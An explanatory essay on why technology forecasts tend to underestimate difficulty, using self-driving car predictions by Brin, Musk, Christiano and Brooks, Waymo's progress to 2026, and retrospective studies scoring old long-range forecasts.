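# Why long-range technology forecasts underestimate difficulty

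## What does it mean to underestimate how hard a technology is?

Technology forecasting means predicting when a new machine or method will exist, how well it will work and how fast people will adopt it. Many forecasts have included dates that passed without the predicted event. In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that people could count on one hand the years until they could experience a self-driving car, according to the Mountain View Voice's *Governor visits Google, signs bill to OK driverless cars* (2012). Five years from then was September 2017, but the general public got its first rides with nobody at the wheel on 8 October 2020, and only in Phoenix, according to an announcement that day by Waymo (2020), the company that grew out of Google's project.

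### Four ways to be too optimistic

Brin was too optimistic about time. People also call a forecast too optimistic when a job takes more work or money than its planners expected, or when the finished product does less than they had described. A forecaster can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

Suppose a firm plans a robot that picks strawberries. Its managers expect the work to take ten engineers four years, or forty engineer-years. They budget $8 million for the engineers, at $200,000 a year each, and $12 million for hardware, for a total of $20 million. They tell growers that the robot will work in any field. After one year the work is going badly, so the managers double the team. The robot goes on sale at the end of year four, as planned, but the firm has used seventy engineer-years, 75% more than expected. Cameras and motors have meanwhile become cheaper, so the hardware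 costs only $6 million and the total is still $20 million. The robot works only in greenhouses, where the fruit hangs at a fixed height. The managers were right about the time and, by luck, the total cost, but they were badly wrong about the effort and also wrong about what the robot would be able to do. A reporter who checked only the launch date would call the forecast good.

In *Software effort estimation terminology*, Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2005) describe a software project that one of them worked on. It involved about forty people, changes to five live systems and a deadline that the customer would not move. Work on one system fell two weeks behind and held up everything else. The team still delivered every function on time and within budget by cutting the testing, and luckily only minor failures followed. Most surveys of estimation would have recorded the project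 as close to perfect.

An "effort estimate" can mean either the most likely effort or that amount plus a safety margin. In a Norwegian company that Grimstad and colleagues followed for two years, estimates of the most likely effort fell short by 11% on average, while projects whose estimates included a safety margin used 8% less effort than estimated. With the margin removed, the padded estimates also fell short by about 10%, so the two groups of estimators were about equally good despite the difference in the raw figures.

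Difficulty is distinct from all four of these quantities. A technology can arrive late because a funder pulled out or a legislature stalled, and a very hard one can arrive on time because somebody tripled the staff. Published forecasts are mostly about dates, which outsiders can check, but a late arrival is only indirect evidence that the forecaster misjudged how hard the problem was.

### Horizon, signed error and milestone

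A forecast's horizon is the time between the day someone makes it and the date it names. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that looked for the track record of long-range forecasts, counts a forecast as long-range only if its horizon is ten years or more. Brin's five-year horizon was fairly short by that standard.

Signed error is the actual date minus the forecast date. It is positive when the technology came later than forecast and negative when it came sooner. Brin's forecast has a signed error of about plus three years. Keeping the sign makes bias visible. A forecaster whose dates are always three years too early has the same average absolute error as one whose dates are three years too early or too late equally often, but only the first is biased. A forecast whose event has not happened yet has no signed error, only a minimum that grows every year.

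Whether a forecast underestimated a technology's difficulty depends on the milestone, the precise event it predicted. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) uses a definition of technology forecasting that covers both a technology's invention and the rate at which it spreads, and decades can separate invention from widespread use.

In 2013, Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, expected the company to release its technology within five years. He added, in TechRadar's *Google wants some form of self-driving cars on roads by 2018*, that "In what form it gets released is still to be determined." Because he gave a window, we can treat the end of it, 2018, as the forecast date and count in calendar years.

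In October 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through the suburbs of Austin in one of the project's prototypes. Waymo (2016) called it the world's first fully self-driven ride. In December 2018 Waymo started a commercial service for a few hundred existing users, with trained drivers supervising the cars (Waymo, 2018). The Phoenix opening followed in 2020. If wide use means service in a dozen cities, a somewhat arbitrary threshold, Waymo passed it in September 2026, when it began letting the public ride in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to fourteen (Compton, 2026).

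| Milestone | Date reached | Signed error against 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration ride with nobody at the wheel | October 2015 | −3 years |
| A first paid service, with supervising drivers | December 2018 | 0 |
| A driverless service open to the public in one city | October 2020 | +2 years |
| The same in a dozen cities | September 2026 | +8 years |

So people who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether Levandowski was early, on time or eight years out. Brin's miss is open to the same kind of dispute. The company invited members of the public into its cars in April 2017, within the five years, and a generous reader could say that those people were "experiencing" the technology.

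Older forecasts are often harder to judge. Open Philanthropy quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which that forecast came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is specific enough to check by looking up the actual figure.

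### Forecasts, targets and promises

A statement with a date in it may express a goal rather than a forecast. In March 2015 Chris Urmson, then the head of Google's self-driving car project, told an audience at the TED conference that his eldest son, then 11, had four and a half years to go before his driving test. He said his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen." MyJoyOnline's report of the talk, *Google wants self-drive cars by 2020*, opened with the aim of making the technology standard on roads within five years. Urmson's quoted words express resolve, but they don't indicate how likely he thought success was.

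In *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation*, the software engineer Steve McConnell distinguishes estimates from targets and commitments. An estimate is a prediction, a target describes something the business would like, and a commitment is a promise to deliver stated functions, at a stated quality, by a stated date. A firm may commit to an earlier date than it estimates. The OTexts online textbook chapter *Forecasting, planning and goals* adds that managers too often set goals without forecasting whether they are realistic.

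Dated statements about technology come in roughly four kinds, and they need different treatment.

- A point date ("2018") has a signed error, so anyone can score it once the event has happened. The trouble is knowing what the forecaster meant. If it was the date by which success was as likely as not, about half of a large batch of such dates should turn out too early. If it was the earliest date at which everything could possibly be ready, nearly all of them will, and the forecaster has done nothing wrong. One of McConnell's rules, in O'Reilly's *Software Estimation Tips*, is to ask for the probability behind any single number.
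- A probability by a date ("60% by the end of 2018") is the easiest kind to score fairly. The usual method, the Brier score, takes the gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, and squares it. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, and lower is better.
- A company target is a wish with a date. An observer can record whether the company met it, but that says little about anyone's judgement. A team may choose a date that it expects to hit one time in four, because a tight date concentrates the work, and it will then miss three times in four just as it expected.
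- A sales promise is something the seller keeps or breaks. It may reflect belief, or a wish to close the sale, and its wording won't reveal which.

The Brier score is hard to game. If the true chance of the event is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the average score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*.

Computing the signed error of targets and promises can still be useful, because customers, investors and legislators plan around them as if they were forecasts. Analysts should describe the result as a measure of how wrong those people's expectations were, not of what the engineers believed.

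Probabilities also let us calculate how strongly a single miss suggests overconfidence. When a perfectly calibrated forecaster calls events 60% likely, they happen 60% of the time, so the forecaster misses four times in ten. An overconfident forecaster whose "60%" events happen only 30% of the time misses seven times in ten. A miss is therefore only 1.75 times as likely (0.7/0.4) if the forecaster is overconfident in this way than if they are calibrated, so one miss is very weak evidence of overconfidence.

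If sixteen of twenty such forecasts miss, the record favours overconfidence over calibration by roughly 480 to 1. A calibrated forecaster should miss about eight, and would miss sixteen or more only about three times in 10,000. This arithmetic assumes that the forecasts are independent, but forecasts about one technology seldom are. Twenty people who all expected driverless taxis by 2020 may have made the same mistake, perhaps about how cars would handle rare events, in which case their twenty misses are little more evidence of overconfidence than a single miss.

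Most past forecasts don't state confidence clearly enough to show whether the forecaster was overconfident. Open Philanthropy found that long-range forecasters often gave no degree of confidence, or used words such as "possibly" and "likely", which readers interpret very differently. Without a number, we can't tell whether a forecaster who was right half the time had claimed 50% confidence, which would be well calibrated, or 90%, which would be overconfident.

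### Two ways to arrive at a date

An inside view is a forecast built from the details and plan of the case at hand. The forecaster lists the remaining tasks, guesses how long each will take and adds up the times. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that decision makers take an inside view because they treat their problem as unique, and that forecasts anchored on plans and scenarios are too optimistic. The best-known result is the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own task to take less time than similar past tasks did.

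A forecaster taking an outside view sets aside the details of the plan and looks at how similar past cases, called the reference class, turned out. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who did most to develop the idea, explains it in McKinsey Quarterly with the example of guessing a woman's height. A sensible person who knows only which city she lives in guesses the average for women there. If they then learn that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team, they adjust their guess, but still start from that average.

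Kahneman encountered this problem on one of his own projects. A colleague compared their team with similar ones, about 40% of which had failed, while the rest had taken seven to ten years. The forecast based on this comparison proved remarkably accurate, which Kahneman attributes to luck. He argues only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and sometimes shows that the inside view is far off.

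An outside view depends heavily on the choice of reference class. In 2012, a forecaster of driverless taxis could have compared them to earlier car features such as cruise control, to driverless trains, to large software projects, or to machines that need a regulator's consent before use. There is no reason to expect these classes to give the same answer, and there is no rule for choosing among them. An outside view can also make the predicted date earlier, if similar technologies mostly came sooner than their builders expected.

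### What counts as a self-driving car

"Self-driving" is a poor milestone because some people use it for a car with no driver present, others for a car whose occupant isn't driving, and others for a car that does any part of the driving. The engineers' association SAE International discourages the word for that reason. Its standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), instead sets out six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), according to what the machine does and what it leaves to a person.

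Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. At Level 1 the system handles either the steering or the speed, and at Level 2 it handles both. The human remains the driver and watches the road throughout, because a Level 2 system will fail to recognise some of what happens ahead. At Level 3 the system does all the driving in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the human may stop supervising but has to take over when prompted.

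A Level 4 system does all the driving within set limits and handles its own failures, for instance by bringing the car to a safe stop, so the people inside are only passengers. SAE International calls these limits the operational design domain, meaning the particular roads, weather, hours or districts the system is designed for. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, describes Level 4 as driving in limited service areas. A robotaxi, a taxi that carries passengers with no human driver in the vehicle, is a Level 4 system if it keeps to such an area.

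Level 5 has no such limits. The system must be able to drive on any road in its region of the world, in any conditions that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage. It may pull over and wait in a white-out or on a flooded road, because a human would have to as well.

The levels are more precise than "self-driving", but they don't make good milestones on their own. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, so a forecast of "Level 4 by 2020" had already come true when it was made, unless it also named the roads. A level also reflects what a system is designed to do, which tests can't fully verify. A car designed for Level 4 is still Level 4 with a test driver at the wheel, ready to take over. Waymo's supervised taxis of 2018 and its driverless ones of 2020 could therefore have the same level, although the table above dates them two years apart.

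## What was forecast for self-driving cars, and what happened?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, keeps a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that senior executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were for 2025 or earlier. According to his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), none of the eighteen had come true, on time or late. Brooks uses the list to show how strong the hype was, so it isn't a random sample, and he judges the predictions strictly.

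The table below also includes two cautious forecasts from 2017 and two recent ones by Waymo. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) named five cities that would open to riders in 2026, and Waymo (2025) wrote a month later that it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. "Unrealised" means the event had not happened by early December 2026.

| Made | By | Milestone | Date named | Outcome |
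|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | People can experience a self-driving car | Sept 2017 | Driverless rides for the public in Oct 2020: +3 years |
| Dec 2015 | Elon Musk, Tesla, in *Fortune* | "Complete autonomy" | About Dec 2017 | Unrealised: at least +9 years |
| Aug 2016 | Ford | Level 4 cars without steering wheels in ride-hailing fleets | 2021 | Unrealised; Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
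| May 2017 | McKinsey, consultants | No fully autonomous cars for ten years | 2027 | Holding, if the phrase means cars that drive anywhere |
| June 2017 | Honda | Automated driving on motorways | 2020 | Level 3 in traffic jams from March 2021: about +0.2 years |
| Nov 2017 | General Motors, owner of Cruise | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Unrealised; GM gave up the service in Dec 2024 |
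| May 2018 | Waymo and Fiat Chrysler | Up to 62,000 minivans for Waymo | None; deliveries from late 2018 | 4,488 vehicles of all kinds in Nov 2026 |
| April 2019 | Musk, at Tesla's Autonomy Day | Over a million robotaxis | 2020 | About 30 cars in late 2025, each with a Tesla employee inside |
| Oct 2025 | Musk | Robotaxis in six more cities | End of 2025 | None of the six |
| Nov 2025 | Waymo | Riders in five new cities | 2026 | All five by 24 Feb 2026 |
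| Dec 2025 | Waymo | A million rides a week | End of 2026 | Just over half a million in Nov 2026 |

Musk's predicted date for self-driving cars kept moving back. In 2015 he said full autonomy was two years away. In October 2016 he expected a Tesla to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he expected a million robotaxis in about a year. He made each forecast no more than about two years ahead, so each failed soon afterward, but he kept making them.

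The minivan order poses a different problem because the announcement gave only a maximum, "up to 62,000", and no date for the last delivery. Waymo could hardly have failed to meet those terms, and no signed error can be calculated from them. Anyone who read the figure as a forecast of fleet size would have expected nearly fourteen times as many vehicles as Waymo had eight years later.

Honda came closest of the older forecasters, but its milestone was much smaller. Its Legend saloon took over the driving only in congested motorway traffic, and the company leased out a hundred of them in Japan. In 2017, Honda had also aimed to have a private car with Level 4 automation by about 2025, which it failed to do.

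Waymo met its five-city forecast ten months early. It had already started running empty cars in Miami on the day of the announcement. Most of the remaining work repeated what it had done elsewhere, and the timing of such work is far easier to predict than that of an invention.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo runs by far the largest American robotaxi service. Its fleet was 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, a figure known because the company had to recall all of them (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Its paid rides grew from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in spring 2026 (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*).

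Since then the public figure has barely moved. A spokesperson was still saying "over half a million" on 17 November, and Waymo's parent, Alphabet, gave no weekly number on its July or October earnings calls, as the forecasting service FutureSearch points out. FutureSearch expects the next official figure, early in 2027, to be around 650,000, with a 10% chance that it exceeds 880,000. Waymo will almost certainly reach a million a week later than it said it would.

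Better data exist for California, where companies must file their numbers with the state. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). But the cars drove 47.9% of their miles in the third quarter with no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. Forecasts of a profitable robotaxi business have probably not come true yet. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026).

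Published counts of Waymo's cities for the autumn of 2026 range from 13 to 15. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) counted ten metropolitan areas in February. Nashville made eleven in April, and three launches in September made fourteen, the number Compton reported. Hong counted 15 cities at the end of October, and Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gave 15 metropolitan areas in November. The extra one is presumably Las Vegas, where Waymo (2026) had some riders by late October but had not yet opened to everyone. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, had already reached 15 in September by counting San José separately from San Francisco.

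The figure of 13 is harder to explain. Herger uses it for metropolitan areas, above a table that lists fourteen. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, attributes "13 operating areas" to the company in mid-November. That would match the number of places open to everyone if Denver and Las Vegas were the two exceptions, but this is a guess.

All of these counts treat a city with a few dozen cars the same as San Francisco, which had more than 1,200 cars covering over 330 square miles, according to Herger's table. Tampa and San Diego each had dozens of cars covering about 50 square miles. San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix together had about two thirds of the fleet.

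Waymo has also withdrawn from freeways twice in one year. It stopped freeway rides in May 2026 because its cars kept driving into closed construction zones, and its recall report in June described more than a dozen such cases. It resumed the rides in late July, after more than two months, though Hubbard notes that access returned gradually.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter reports that the department gave no timeline for lifting the restriction. The two recalls later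 that month concerned closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control, such as a police officer's hand signals, according to Rivers and to Sinkewicz (2026) in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*.

Tesla and Zoox, which Amazon owns, are well behind. Tesla opened its service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. In October Musk spoke of having 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, but by November he spoke of doubling the fleet. On 1 January 2026 Brooks found no sign that the fleet had even doubled. Later that month Musk announced the first Austin rides without an employee in the car.

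Zoox has built a vehicle with no steering wheel. At the start of 2026, it was giving free rides to people who had applied, in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. In late February, the Associated Press's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026) still described Zoox as testing in only a few cities.

China has several large robotaxi services. The biggest is Apollo Go, run by the search company Baidu. In November 2025, Baidu reported that Apollo Go had given more than 250,000 fully driverless rides in its best week that October. Three months later, Waymo announced 400,000 rides a week, less than twice as many. American forecasts about "the first" or "ten cities" usually exclude China implicitly.

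### Christiano's bets on ten cities

Paul Christiano, a researcher best known for his work on training AI systems with human feedback, made one of the few early numerical forecasts. Early in 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. He then made about a dozen similar bets, because almost everyone he spoke to disagreed. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016, 50 to 60% by mid-2017, and below 50% by 2018.

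He lost them all. In July 2023 Phoenix was the only city that clearly counted. Cruise operated in several other cities, but some of its services had waiting lists, and in San Francisco many users could ride only at night and in half the city.

At his estimate of 60%, an even bet had an expected gain of 20 cents per dollar staked. He later thought that 30 to 40% would have been right given what he knew in 2016, which would have meant an expected loss of 20 to 40 cents. He reasoned that he had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field, that ten cities is a lot, and that expert consensus reflects knowledge of obstacles that experts can't easily put into words. He also thought that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, since the timing depended on unforeseeable events like the pandemic.

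The Brier score for his 60% is 0.36. For 30 to 40% it would have been 0.09 to 0.16, and for the 10% that he thought unreasonable, 0.01. That ranking doesn't mean much, because all the scores depend on a single event.

In the summer of 2023, somebody asked Christiano whether he would bet at even odds that a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the fifty largest American cities by July 2028. He said yes and gave a median of about 2.5 years, which meant about the end of January 2026. He warned that he knew only what companies had announced publicly, and he had changed the number from 2 to 2.5 within a minute of posting it.

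The tenth city opened on 24 February 2026, when Waymo launched in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando at once. Before that it had Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. There are two complications. Orlando is a large metropolitan area, but the city itself is too small to be among the fifty largest, so on Christiano's wording the tenth was Nashville, where public rides began on 7 April according to Panzer (2026), in *Waymo Starts Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service in Nashville*. (If Zoox's rides in Las Vegas count, the answer is 24 February again.)

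The other complication is that Waymo launches by invitation and admits everyone else later. It opened Nashville to everyone on 25 June (Waymo, 2026). Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gives 4 August for Dallas, and Waymo announced the same for Houston on 20 August. San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa followed on 14 October. Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta had opened to everyone earlier, so the October openings brought the total to at least ten of the fifty largest cities.

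| What counts as ten cities | Date reached | Error against July 2023 | Error against January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten metropolitan areas, some by invitation | 24 Feb 2026 | +2.6 years | +1 month |
| Ten of the fifty largest cities, some by invitation | 7 April 2026 | +2.7 years | +2 months |
| Ten of the fifty largest cities, open to anyone | 14 Oct 2026 | +3.2 years | +8 or 9 months |

So the second forecast was very good, even on the strictest reading, and the even bet on July 2028 would have won well before that date. But he was forecasting in 2023 from a much better position, because driverless taxis already existed and the remaining uncertainty was mostly about how fast two or three companies would expand. One good median is also little evidence of skill. He gave another median of 3.5 years, or early 2027, for the service to be able to handle over half of commutes in each of ten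 cities. That forecast looks likely to be missed, since the service areas in several cities are 50 square miles.

Most of the people Christiano talked to in technology and academia thought that a 50% chance of self-driving cars by 2023 was too high. The three who worked on self-driving cars thought it seemed crazy. He thinks the only evidence of wild optimism is vague headlines, Elon Musk, and company valuations, which even a modest chance of success could justify.

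That deserves some weight, because people were willing to bet money against him. But the sample is small and skewed, since a man looking for bets mostly remembers those who disagreed. Some insiders, including Levandowski and Urmson at Google, were plainly optimistic in public. Still, the evidence suggests that the dates in the newspapers were earlier than those a typical engineer would have given in private. The sceptics can't claim too much credit either, because if even odds on seven years seemed crazy to them, they should have been rather surprised that it took less than ten.

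### Brooks's predictions and the humans who help

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, artificial intelligence and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. For most of them he gave a "no earlier than" date. Five of the predictions are about driverless taxis in the United States.

- A first service in a major city, with fixed pick-up and drop-off points and restrictions on weather and time of day, would come no earlier than 2021.
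- Services covering a wider area in ten major cities, using cars that people also drive at other times, would come no earlier than 2025.
- The same in fifty of the hundred biggest cities would come no earlier than 2028.
- A service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points, even within a restricted area, would come no earlier than 2032.
- Services on every street in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York, would come no earlier than 2035, unless those areas banned parking and human drivers first.

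In 2026, Brooks judged that his predictions across all three fields had held up pretty well and had, if anything, been slightly too optimistic. But a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens before the date, so it looks equally good whether the event happens a year later or never. Brooks deserves credit for choosing dates near enough to risk being wrong, since using 2100 for every prediction would have given him an even better record.

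Brooks's prediction for 2032 appears to have been wrong by eight years. In his January 2025 review, he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", but he did not count it, mainly because the cars have human help. When a Waymo can't determine how to proceed, it can send a request to a person in a control centre, who looks at the camera images and sends back advice.

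An empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past a lorry outside Brooks's house. The lorry had a nine-foot load hanging from its tail lift, and Brooks stood in the car's way each time. After a pause, the car turned partway round, stopped, and then drove off uphill. Brooks infers that a remote worker had told it where to go.

Waymo's cars seem to qualify as self-driving under Brooks's own definition, even though remote staff help them. He defines the original idea as a car with no driver on board and no remote driver "offering control inputs", and he accepts that Waymo's remote staff give high-level commands and don't take the wheel. He also says that everybody understood "self-driving" to exclude remote help, and that Level 4 promises something more, but the 2018 prediction doesn't mention remote help. SAE International's standard allows a Level 4 vehicle to use remote assistance, in which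 a distant person gives the system information or advice while the system goes on driving. The standard distinguishes this from remote driving, in which the person steers and brakes.

Brooks wrote that cars were believed to need human help every few miles. Hubbard's figures for California in the third quarter of 2026 show 161,824 stops at which Waymo's remote team helped a car, in 33.3 million miles. There was about one such stop every 200 miles, or four for every hundred rides, so at least 96% of rides had none. The filings may omit questions that a remote worker answered while the car was moving, so the true rate of contact could be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to match what Brooks had heard.

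Brooks has stronger evidence about what happens when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a human to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary Waymos blocked intersections. An average of one stop in 200 miles doesn't show this dependence on staff, because the requests came together. Waymo also pays people about $20 a time, through an app called Honk, for jobs like closing a door that a passenger left open. All this help costs money, and Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether the business is ever profitable.

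Brooks's economic argument is good, but it doesn't settle whether the event he described in 2018 has happened. His original wording gives him a better defence, because it required arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points. He took two dozen Waymo rides in 2025 and complains that the car chose where to collect him and rarely dropped him at his door. His prediction for 2032 still stands if "arbitrary" means as flexible as an ordinary taxi, regardless of who is in the control centre. But if it means that a passenger can ask for more or less any address in the area and get out close to it, he was eight years too pessimistic.

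Loose wording gives optimists the same kind of leeway. Brin's defenders can point to "experience" and Levandowski's to "in what form". A sceptic who adds a condition about remote staff after the service has opened is changing the test, just as an optimist does by dropping the condition that the public can ride. Anyone who adopts Brooks's rule also has to apply it to every forecast. Under that rule, no driverless taxi service has ever opened in an American city, Christiano's tenth city is still to come, and Brin's error is more than nine years and growing. But a rule that ignored remote staff altogether would let a company assign a remote driver to each car and call it driverless. Allowing remote staff to advise the cars but not drive them avoids both results, and the errors below are calculated on that basis.

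Brooks's other predictions about taxis are less contentious. If Phoenix's suburbs count as a major city, the first service began twelve weeks before his date of 2021. Services reached ten cities in 2026, after his date of 2025, and his extra condition about cars that people also drive themselves remains unmet. His date for fifty cities is 2028. In January 2026 he estimated that Waymo would end the year in ten cities and would have to quintuple that number in 2027 to prove him wrong. It reached fifteen by the end of October, so it would need to more than triple that number. He will probably be right, but by a smaller margin than he expected. His prediction for 2035 still has eight years to run.

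### How late was the field?

The first driverless service open to the public arrived about three years later than Brin had forecast. He had allowed five years and it took eight, which is 60% longer. Levandowski's five years ran out early in 2018, about 2.7 years before the service opened, or two counting by calendar year. The service opened slightly earlier than Brooks had forecast.

Self-driving car services reached ten cities 2.6 years after Christiano's date of July 2023, or 3.2 years after it counting only cities where anyone can ride. By the first count, the wait was nearly ten years instead of a little over seven, or about 35% longer. He had given a 60% chance of reaching ten cities by July 2023, so his even-odds date must have been somewhat earlier and the overrun against it a little larger. The companies that made promises about their own services did much worse. Ford and GM left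 the business without reaching their milestones.

No car can yet drive itself anywhere, which is what Level 5 autonomy requires. At the start of 2026, Brooks knew of no company that claimed to have reached it. At the end of November, Waymo's driverless cars were still not carrying passengers on freeways, and storms in the Bay Area had just stopped the service for about two days. In December 2015, Musk forecast complete autonomy within two years. Eleven years have now passed, so his forecast was off by at least nine. The ten-year period in McKinsey's forecast ends in May 2027.

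## Do long-range technology forecasts usually come out too early?

Most of the missed forecasts about self-driving cars were too early, but people study that technology partly because it disappointed them, so we can't infer from its record how forecasts usually turn out. A fairer test is to check every forecast in a large batch of old ones, chosen without looking at which came true. Researchers have done this several times since 2002 and have reported success rates for long-range forecasts ranging from 14% to 76%. Much of the difference comes from how they scored the forecasts.

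### Forecasts with a deadline

In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely to arrive by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each forecast from 1 to 5. Ratings of 1 and 2 were for remarkable and good predictions that had come true, 3 meant "not yet", 4 meant "just wrong", and 5 meant the judge wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. This is fairly strict, since a forecast rated 2 by six experts and 3 by the other two would average 2.25 and fail. About 45 of the hundred forecasts passed.

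The judges gave some of their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. They rated human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives near the bottom.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of those opinions. Muehlhauser (2017) considered reading their phrase "a great likelihood" as only 65 to 90%, but rejected this because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener would have bet on those at even money, give or take a factor of five, which implies probabilities between 17% and 83%. They must therefore have given each of the hundred "very likely" innovations a probability above 83%, and should have expected fewer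 than 17 misses, but they had about 55.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a much better record. They took 81 forecasts about the military technology of 2020 from works that five authors wrote in the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the forecasts in their own fields, with at least four judges for each forecast. A forecast scored 1 if by 2020, in any country, the system had passed its qualification tests, was on sale, or was in at least experimental use. Judges could also give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

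There are some reasons to discount that figure. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to judge, and the judges still had to guess what many of the others meant. Some forecasts nearly contradicted each other. One author said that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, while two others expected a laser on an aircraft that could destroy another aircraft, so at least one forecast was almost bound to be right and another wrong, whatever happened. On the other hand, Kott and Perconti changed statements like "X is possible if the research succeeds" to "X will be available", which made the forecasters look more confident than they were.

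We can't tell from either study whether forecasts are too early more often than too late. Both used a deadline, so an invention that arrived twenty years before it counted the same as one that arrived a month before. Nearly all the misses are therefore things that hadn't arrived in time. Neither study counted technologies that arrived without being forecast, which Kott and Perconti consider perhaps their most serious limitation. A forecaster who never thought of a technology underestimated it more than one who dated it twenty years too late, but neither study counts that omission as an error.

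### Forecasts with a date

To detect both kinds of error, an auditor needs forecasts that name a date and a rule for how close is close enough. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the date. If someone in year *M* forecasts an event for year *F*, and it happens in year *A*, the forecast succeeds when

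|*A* − *F*| ≤ 0.3 × (*F* − *M*).

Each forecast's window extends 30% of its horizon on either side of the predicted date. A 1990 forecast for 2000 has a ten-year horizon, so its window runs from 1997 to 2003. A 1990 forecast for 2020 has a margin of nine years on either side. Sergey Brin's five-year forecast of 2012 has a margin of only a year and a half, and the first public driverless rides came about nineteen months after that window closed.

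The 30% rule is much stricter than Kott and Perconti's. Suppose an analyst in 1996 forecast a weapon for 2020 and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti's judges would have given the forecast full marks. Under the 30% rule it fails, because the weapon appeared before the window opened in late 2012.

Fye and colleagues checked about 300 forecasts. Kott and Perconti report that 38 to 39% of those with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those with longer horizons did. A larger follow-up in 2012 began with 2,279 forecasts, of which the analysts could verify 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

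*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), commissioned by Open Philanthropy, applied the same rule to horizons of ten years or more. Carie Mullins had also worked on the earlier study. Her team took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents, most of them from the 1960s to the 1980s, and could establish what had happened for 435. The success rate was 35% overall and nearly the same at every horizon (34% at ten years, 33% at eleven to twenty, and 37% beyond twenty).

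The same group of analysts, using the same rule, found a 14% success rate for long-range forecasts in one study and more than twice that in the next. The choice of documents probably explains much of the difference. Two NASA reports from the 1970s supplied 34 of Mullins's 152 successes. In one of them, 68% of the forecasts were right, compared with only about one in six in a 1964 survey of experts by RAND, a research institute. Some of NASA's forecasts were also very easy, such as one that spacecraft would send more data back to Earth between 1975 and 2000 than they had in 1974.

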